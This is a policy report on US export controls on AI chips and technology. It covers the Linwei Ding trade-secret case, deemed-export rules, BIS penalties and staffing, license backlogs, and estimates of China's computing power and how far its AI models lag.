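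While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. The uploads went on for about a year, and Google didn't discover them until late 2023.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out those seven counts in August. The trade-secret convictions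 stood, but Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today puts the additional fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

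The case shows how hard it is to prove that a theft served Beijing. In late 2023, Ding applied to a Shanghai government talent program and wrote about helping China build world-class computing power, but his uploads had ended months earlier. A start-up founder who steals for personal profit can still strengthen China's AI industry, but only the lesser charge applies.

The government can also sanction foreigners involved in major trade-secret theft without convicting them, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023. The State Department first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In October it sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus. China Money Network's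 *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer make significant investments in them. This could hurt an investor that needs foreign money, but probably matters little to a small start-up with Chinese backers.

### When a conversation is an export

Under the deemed export rule, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer from China reads controlled blueprints in California, or hears a colleague explain them in a meeting, the employer has exported the technology to China. The rule uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Employers must state on common work-visa forms whether they need a license for the worker.

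In its 2023 rule, BIS exempted deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, from the license requirement for AI chip technology. A Chinese engineer in Santa Clara can therefore work on designs that Nvidia would need a license to email to the same person in Shanghai. Unpublished methods for training models have no export classification number of their own, and sharing them with a Chinese employee would normally not require a license either.

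The rule has more effect on chip manufacturing. When BIS put export controls on the know-how for gate-all-around transistors in 2024, it gave companies a general permission for foreign staff who already worked on them, evidently so the companies would not lose people they depended on. New hires from China could still need a license.

### Would tighter rules on people help?

The United States could require licenses for Chinese nationals who work on frontier models, or bar them from that work. Doing so might have prevented some thefts, but it could also exclude many leading researchers. According to a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had done their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States.

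Most of these researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 were still there. A rule that drove them out would send far more knowledge to China than Ding did. A famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's missile program after the United States accused him of communist sympathies and deported him in 1955.

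A strict rule would also do little about know-how that Chinese companies develop at home. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

Departing staff can legally take their experience with them. Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher, Shunyu Yao, its chief AI scientist in 2025. Trade-secret law forbids taking files, but a US court can't bar someone from a job merely because of what they know. US citizens and permanent residents need a license to support certain advanced chip production in China, but BIS has no similar rule for people who build AI models there.

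A developer can reduce the risk without restricting staff by nationality. It can limit access to weights and key designs to the few people who need them, log every large download, and check more closely when someone resigns. These measures also work against American insiders, whom a nationality rule would miss. Two of the three people charged over the Thai server orders were US citizens.

### Which losses last

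| Route | What the rival gets | Can anyone reverse it? | Main US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Skills from one version of a model | The developer can cut off access but can't recover saved replies | Contract and computer-fraud law; possible sanctions |
| Theft of weights | The complete model | No, but newer models reduce its value | Trade-secret and computer-crime law; export law for some recipients and uses |
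| Theft of documents | Designs, code and plans | Rarely; a US court can order someone to stop using them | Trade-secret and espionage law; export law if the technology is controlled |
| Departing staff | Experience and judgment | Only if the person comes back | Trade-secret law for files; deemed-export rules for some technology |

Public evidence is by far the strongest for distillation, partly because developers can see it in their own logs. A successful theft of weights might never become public, so the lack of a known case involving a leading American model is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

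The routes also differ in how often a rival has to succeed. A rival that distills a model has to repeat the work whenever a better model appears, which gives the developer another chance to block it, and one that hires an engineer gets knowledge that soon starts to go out of date. Stealing the weights once gives the rival everything the model can do. Developers therefore have good reason to guard the weights most strictly, even though distillation gets most of the attention in Washington.

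## Penalties and the capacity to enforce

When BIS finds that a company has sold restricted goods to the wrong customer, it can respond with anything from a warning letter to a fine of several hundred million dollars. If the violation was deliberate, the Justice Department can also seek a prison sentence. Penalties have grown since 2025, but they mainly deter companies that think BIS may catch them and that have something to lose.

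### From a warning letter to prison

Most cases never reach a court. BIS negotiates a settlement with the company, and the assistant secretary for export enforcement, David Peters, decides the agency's position with advice from an internal board. According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. A server with eight advanced chips costs $300,000 or more, so for AI hardware the maximum is nearly always twice the transaction's value.

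Officials can combine a fine with other measures, or use those measures alone.

| Measure | Who decides | Limit or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Assistant secretary for export enforcement | $374,474 or twice the transaction value, per violation |
| Temporary denial order | Assistant secretary, without hearing the company first | No dealings in items under the EAR for 180 days; renewable, for up to a year if violations continue |
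| Denial order after a conviction | Commerce Secretary | The same ban for up to 10 years |
| Entity Listing | A committee of officials from several departments | License requirement with no end date |
| Seizure | Federal agents and customs officers | The owner loses the goods |
| Criminal conviction | Justice Department prosecutors and a court | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation |

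A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted willfully, but the committee needs only reasonable grounds to think that a foreign company threatens US interests to add it to the Entity List. Officials can therefore list a company when they don't have enough evidence to fine it.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters, made 232 seizures and completed 53 administrative cases, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions. Many of these had nothing to do with chips, since the same agents also pursue people who smuggle guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

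### What a company gains by confessing

A company that finds a violation in its own records can report it to BIS in a voluntary self-disclosure. For a serious violation, BIS assigns an agent and an attorney, and the Justice Department may add a prosecutor, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance*. In less serious cases, BIS may accept training and better procedures instead of a fine.

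BIS's 2024 penalty guidelines set these starting points, which officials then adjust for things like cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance program:

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the transaction value |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

Disclosure therefore halves the starting point for the fine. Based on fines alone, disclosing makes sense only if the company thinks BIS is more than 50 percent likely to find out anyway, and few companies would think it that likely.

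The chance to avoid prosecution is often the stronger reason for a company to disclose a violation. The German engineering company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million over sensors and software that two of its German subsidiaries had supplied to Huawei. The goods were made in Germany, but the foreign direct product rule covered them. The Justice Department declined to bring charges, citing Bosch's disclosure, cooperation and fixes to its compliance program, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

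### The largest recent settlements

The chip design software company Cadence sold about $45 million of software, hardware and technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List and bought under the name Central South CAD Center. Cadence's lawyers eventually noticed the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then supplied an associated business. In July 2025, Cadence pleaded guilty and admitted 61 civil violations.

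The case against Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, concerned 56 shipments to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. After BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff then treated the machines as Korean under a customs test for imports that isn't in the EAR. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the violations to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. BIS still imposed the maximum penalty. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that the company must also conduct two internal audits.

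The table also includes two smaller cases over sales to Russia, to show how much the ratio varies.

| Company | Sales involved | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, civil penalty only | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 |
| Cadence, civil and criminal combined | $45.3 million | $140 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Integra Technologies | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 0.5 |
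| Andritz | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 0.5 |

(Cadence's civil penalty can exceed twice its sales because the limit applies to each violation separately, and small transactions fall under the fixed amount instead.)

BIS describes these results as a dramatic change. Its civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But Cadence accounted for 88 percent of the civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and the rest came to about $13 million, not far above the $10 million total for calendar 2024. The 2024 baseline was also low. In 2023, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million in a single case, still the record.

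Fines also seem to be rising over a longer period. CSIS reported in September 2026 that they had reached about three times their recent average. But one or two cases can change the total so much that a single year's figure is a poor measure of how many violators BIS is catching.

### When does breaking the rules pay?

Suppose a company can make a forbidden sale of $100 million and earn $20 million from it. If BIS fines it twice the value of the sale, it loses $200 million. The sale has a negative expected profit only if

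chance of a fine > profit ÷ fine = 20 ÷ 200 = 10 percent

The threshold depends heavily on how strict the settlement is. Here is the same sale with the multiples from actual cases.

| Multiple used | Fine on a $100 million sale | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, combined (3.1) | $309 million | 6.5 percent |
| Applied Materials (2.0) | $200 million | 10 percent |
| Andritz (0.5) | $50 million | 40 percent |

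A profit of 20 percent is also low for this industry. Applied Materials had a gross margin of about 47 percent when it made the shipments to SMIC. At that margin, the maximum fine deters a seller only if the seller's chance of receiving it is above 23 percent.

Delay weakens the fine further. Applied Materials settled about three and a half years after the last shipment in the case. If a company can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $200 million fine paid after that long is equivalent to $143 million today. In the original example, this raises the threshold from 10 to 14 percent.

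Nobody knows the chance of getting caught, since that would require knowing how many violations BIS misses. For a large public company, the formula also leaves out legal fees, damage to its reputation and the risk of a denial order, all of which make the sale less attractive. But the shareholders pay the fine, so a sales manager who may already have collected a bonus is probably more worried about prison than about the fine.

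A shell company with $1 million in the bank can't pay more than $1 million, whatever BIS demands. The chance of a fine would have to exceed 2,000 percent to make the $20 million profit unattractive, which is impossible. A denial order does little to deter such a company either.

Seizing the goods works better against such a company. If the smuggler has paid $80 million for servers it hopes to sell for $100 million, it expects to lose money when the chance of losing the shipment is above 20 percent. If the buyer in China paid in advance, the buyer takes that loss. Prison also deters, but only people whom American agents can arrest, and two defendants in the Super Micro case are fugitives.

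*Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) points out that a foreign manufacturer can face American criminal charges even if it has no factory or employees in the United States. Bosch had good reason to cooperate because it does a lot of business in the country, but a trading company in Shenzhen with no American assets can ignore the same charges as long as its owners are careful about where they travel.

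### Higher fines and paid informers

Peters (2026) wants Congress to raise the maximum penalty. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in February 2026, he said the current penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the fixed amount of about $374,000 with roughly $1.2 million for violations of the rules on weapons exports. That comparison matters little for AI servers, where the value of the transaction sets the limit.

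The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise both figures, to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025), and the U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* contains the same increases. In the $100 million example, a fine at the new maximum would lower the threshold from 10 to 5 percent, but the increase would make no difference for companies that can't pay the existing fines.

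The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a bill that would give the government ten years to bring a case, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The normal limit is five years. The extra time could matter in smuggling cases, since investigators may need years to trace servers through several countries.

Paying informers would make fines more likely rather than larger. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would give them 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their tips. Under those terms, an employee who had reported Applied Materials could have received between $25 million and $76 million. Few warehouse workers or accountants would ignore such an offer. Their employers would know this, and would have more reason to report their own violations before an employee did.

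One weakness of awards based on fines is that a tip about a shell company may produce no fine to share. BIS could solve this by also paying a fixed sum for tips that lead to a seizure or an arrest. It may soon have money for rewards. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft dated 12 November, lists "awards of compensation to informers" among the things BIS could spend its budget on.

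### How many people are doing the work?

BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 is $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Nvidia takes in about that much every four and a half hours, though much of its revenue comes from American customers. BIS also has to watch machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other products. Megaspeed alone bought equipment worth about 20 times BIS's annual budget.

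The enforcement unit gets $122 million of that budget. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress for a large increase. His testimony, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, gives these figures:

| Enforcement unit | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

The Senate draft would give BIS as a whole $414 million, close to the $450 million it requested. New money won't help immediately, because BIS has to hire and train people first. It may also not know exactly whom it needs, since the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that it had no long-term workforce plan and had last tried to make one for the whole bureau in 2016.

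The shortage is worst in the places smugglers use most. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, though the hiring since then may have improved this. BIS made 1,840 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2025. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects twice a year would take 234 checks, or 13 percent of that total, not counting any sites in Singapore or Thailand.

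Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. On average agents do, since the enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and its work produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But that money mostly comes from large companies that can pay. If Congress judged the unit by its income, agents would have less reason to spend two years on a bankrupt smuggler, even one who had sent more chips to China.

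### The license backlog

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In fiscal 2023 it had processed 37,943 in an average of 38 days, according to Maritime Professional. The average had already reached 60 days in 2024, according to BIS, so most of the slowdown came before the Trump administration took office.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. Both sets of numbers can be true, because an average of finished applications leaves out any that BIS hasn't decided. The agency could leave the hardest cases undecided without raising its average. The council's members do business with China, which makes their applications harder than most.

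The delays cost companies sales. More than half of those that answered a survey for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* in early 2026 said they had lost business because of them. The true share may be lower, since companies with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, but an honest foreign buyer who waits a year for a license has an obvious reason to buy from another supplier.

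The November 2026 rule adds to this queue by requiring licenses for five more countries and for large rentals to Chinese companies. BIS staff also have to read the reports on sales to American-owned companies. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't establish how much of the problem more licensing would solve, compared with better enforcement of earlier controls.

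### Pressure on other governments

BIS could have less work to do if foreign governments caught more smugglers. The November rule's threats against countries that tolerate evasion are meant to encourage this. One threat is to lower a country's standing in the export control system, which could deprive its companies of license exceptions for many kinds of goods, including some unrelated to AI.

The administration has also used rewards. Lutnick said in March 2025 that the United States would write export control commitments into trade deals, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). BIS has since reported agreements that require several countries to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement. In July 2026 it gave the UAE more favorable treatment under the EAR.

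The threats will be hard to carry out. A country can have a lot of smuggling without tolerating it, and Malaysia and Singapore are both investigating suspected cases. Malaysian factories also package and test a significant share of the world's chips, so the threatened import restrictions would hurt American companies that depend on those factories. An angry government may also be slow to let inspectors in. The threats are probably most useful if Washington asks for specific things, such as customs records or a criminal investigation, and punishes only a refusal.

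### Why isn't enforcement stronger?

Kessler blames a lack of resources. He told Congress that his officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle". The staffing figures and the long gaps between shipments and charges support this explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million, but Congress gave the bureau less. The administration also caused some of the shortage. In early 2025 it withheld $20 million, about a tenth of BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

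Critics argue instead that trade talks with China have been overriding enforcement. The clearest evidence is the affiliates rule, which BIS suspended as part of the truce with Beijing, not for lack of staff. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension by two months from 9 November. China extended the suspension of its own measures by two months the same day, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026).

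Entity List additions support the same conclusion. BIS added about 140 names between March and October 2025, then none through at least late July 2026. Its enforcement budget grew during that time, so a lack of money can't easily explain the halt, and the timing fits the truce much better.

In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that officials had held back the listing of more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. She writes in one place that BIS refused to list them and in another that the administration blocked BIS from doing so. The difference matters because a larger budget wouldn't get the companies listed if BIS was under orders not to list them.

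But the trade talks didn't prevent the record year for fines or the charges against a Chinese businessman in the Super Micro case. BIS also reports granting only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, while the Biden administration granted over 2,100 in four years. One possible explanation for this mixed record is whom each measure hurts. A fine on Applied Materials hurts an American company and matters little to Beijing, whereas adding a Chinese company to the Entity List hurts that company and may bring retaliation, for instance through China's controls on rare earths.

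Neither explanation fully accounts for the license backlog. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that Kessler has been much more personally involved in licensing than his predecessors, who rarely weighed in on individual applications. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day. Hiring another 370 enforcement staff won't speed up the difficult ones if they all have to wait for Kessler.

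More money would therefore probably help most with investigations and site visits, and least with decisions that could upset Beijing. For example, BIS could extend the suspension of the affiliates rule again in January in return for Chinese concessions, however many staff it had.

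## Measuring whether the controls work

People who disagree about the chip controls often want different things from them. If Chinese companies have less computing power but Nvidia has lost most of its sales in China, the controls have served one aim and set back another.

| What success could mean | How to measure it | Main weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies have less computing power | Chips they own or rent, adjusted for speed | Smugglers and rental companies don't publish figures, and a total doesn't show who uses the chips |
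| Chinese models fall further behind | Months until they match an American model's test scores | Copying and better methods affect the lag too, and developers don't release all their models |
| China's military uses fewer American chips | Military purchasing records | Most purchases are secret, and some uses need only a few chips |
| American companies have a larger market share | Share of AI chip sales | It rises when they sell China the chips the controls are meant to withhold |

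CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI, not semiconductors themselves. On that view, the first two measures matter most, and growth in China's chip industry would count as a failure only if it gave Chinese developers enough computing power to compete at the frontier.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public estimate, puts China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing speed of one H100 chip.

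| Source of computing power | Middle estimate | 90 percent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulations built on reported cases |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and chip specifications |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation built on data centers that serve Chinese companies |

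The number for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. About 1.5 million H20s account for nearly half of it. Counting in H100-equivalents ignores the H20's fast memory, so the estimate probably understates how many users Chinese companies can serve.

The smuggling figure is much less reliable. The announcement of one prosecution, the Super Micro case, led ChinaTalk to raise its middle estimate for 2025 alone by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled through 2025 is 660,000.

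To estimate chip rentals by Chinese companies abroad, ChinaTalk added up the known projects and included an allowance for undiscovered ones. Chinese companies seem able to train large models on these chips, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay seems unlikely to matter much, since nearly all the traffic in a training run stays inside the data center. Many Chinese developers also reportedly train their models abroad already.

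A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it could be partly luck.

A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it is the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's numbers imply the equivalent of about 1.8 million inside China.

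Lists of known data centers give lower totals. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems.

### China's share and America's

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which left out smuggled chips.
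- About 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
- ChinaTalk's total, which includes rentals, is 14 percent of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents that it uses.

Epoch AI calculated from customs records and domestic production data that the United States has received 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022, about seven times as much as China. If the same share applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 14 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

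China's 5 percent share has been shrinking, which is what the controls were meant to do. But American companies have spent so much on data centers that China's share would probably have fallen without the controls.

National totals can also mislead, because nobody trains a model on a whole country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes this point with rough shares of the world's advanced computing power: about 15 percent for Google, 5 to 10 percent for OpenAI and barely 1 percent for DeepSeek. If Beijing made its companies pool their chips, one Chinese project could have as much computing power as an American rival, even though China had far less overall.

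### Huawei's output and what limits it

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is also nearly seven times as powerful. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Other estimates are lower. The Hudson Institute cites a projection by another Washington think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

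The tightest limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI worked out the 1.5 million from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Number | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled, and smuggled HBM |
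| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of these chips use HBM made in China. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide, a trade worth over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

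Epoch AI estimated the smuggled share from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

Chipmaking tools are the other main limit. Because of export controls on the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, the Chinese foundry SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. Huawei can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect:

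share of large dies that work = (share of small dies that work)^(large area ÷ small area)

In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 square millimeters in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950, which by the same calculation would raise the working share from 18 to 35 percent. Smaller dies are also less powerful, and the Ascend 950 has only about half the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

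Huawei's data centers show the effect of the controls. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. The site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents now and will have 141,000 in early 2028.

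Huawei has ways to make up some of the difference. It is about to sell systems that link up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, it hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well those links perform. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, and China can still import many of the tools for this, but the company's first AI chip made this way isn't due until 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028.

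### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long a Chinese developer takes to match an American score.

Newer figures mostly compare open-weight models, whoever made them, with closed ones. The leading open models are now Chinese, so these figures are still a fair guide:

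- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) got about 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete. Over that time, the tasks that closed models can handle become about 1.74 times as long.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind.

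So the lag seems to have shortened while the controls were in force, but it may now be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that it could reach nine months because of the export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Raschka's measurement, made six days later, doesn't show such a gap yet.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The longer lag is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

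Old benchmarks also become too easy to show differences between the best models, so a fixed set can make the gap appear to close when it hasn't. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this by dividing the past few years into eras and using the benchmarks that mattered in each.

Caixin Global (2026) also reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test. If the two models scored 95 and 97.7 percent, for example, the better one would make less than half as many mistakes.

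### Why a large chip gap produces a short lag

It may seem odd that a country with a seventh of America's computing power is only a few months behind. Part of the explanation is that AI improves so quickly. Suppose that frontier developers use four to five times as much computing power each year and that better methods make it go three times as far. Their effective computing power then grows about 13-fold a year. A developer that knows the same methods but has fewer chips lags by:

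lag in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(13)

| American developer's advantage in computing power | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |

The calculation is crude because it ignores distillation, which shortens the lag, and the time Chinese developers need to learn new American methods, which lengthens it. But it shows that the lag is an insensitive measure of how well the controls work. Halving a Chinese developer's computing power, a great success by the first measure, would add only about three months to the lag. If the November 2026 rule ended all foreign rentals, it would remove 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total and add about two months.

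A lag in test scores also doesn't measure how many people a company can serve. A Chinese developer might have a model nearly as good as an American one but lack the chips to offer it to millions of customers.

### What Chinese developers say

IFP quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation. The next month Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

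A Huawei executive claimed nearly the opposite in 2025, saying that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Each company had a reason to say what it did, since Huawei wants customers to trust its chips and DeepSeek wants Washington to relax the controls. DeepSeek's actions are better evidence. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run.

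Chinese chips have improved since then. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes them as running popular models and starting to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If the claim is right, Chinese hardware can now handle large training runs, though possibly with a lot more engineering work.

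### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Chinese developers have become efficient. DeepSeek V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on many tests with about a twelfth of the training computation. One reason is that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

It is less clear that the controls caused this. Researchers at Google had published the basic idea, called mixture of experts, years before the controls, and every developer saves money by using fewer chips. The clearest effects of the controls are narrower, such as the software DeepSeek wrote to get around the H800's slower links.

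Efficiency doesn't make up for a chip shortage either. DeepSeek publishes most of its methods, so an American developer can use them on ten times as many chips. Efficiency gains matter more if the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can help design a weapon. Each gain lowers the number of chips needed to reach that level, so a limit on chips only delays China.

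### Have the controls built up Huawei?

The strongest evidence that the controls have backfired is Nvidia's loss of market share. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Tom's Hardware reported that its share was below 60 percent in 2025, when Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI.

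Counting chips understates Chinese suppliers' progress, because US controls limited Nvidia's sales in China mostly to the weak H20. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese chips provide about twice as much processing power as all legal imports since 2020.

Huawei also benefits from developers' feedback, which sales figures don't capture. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI developers keep finding its faults. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei chips, they will find the faults in Huawei's software too. Epoch AI thinks this could speed up Huawei's progress, although its software is still years behind Nvidia's.

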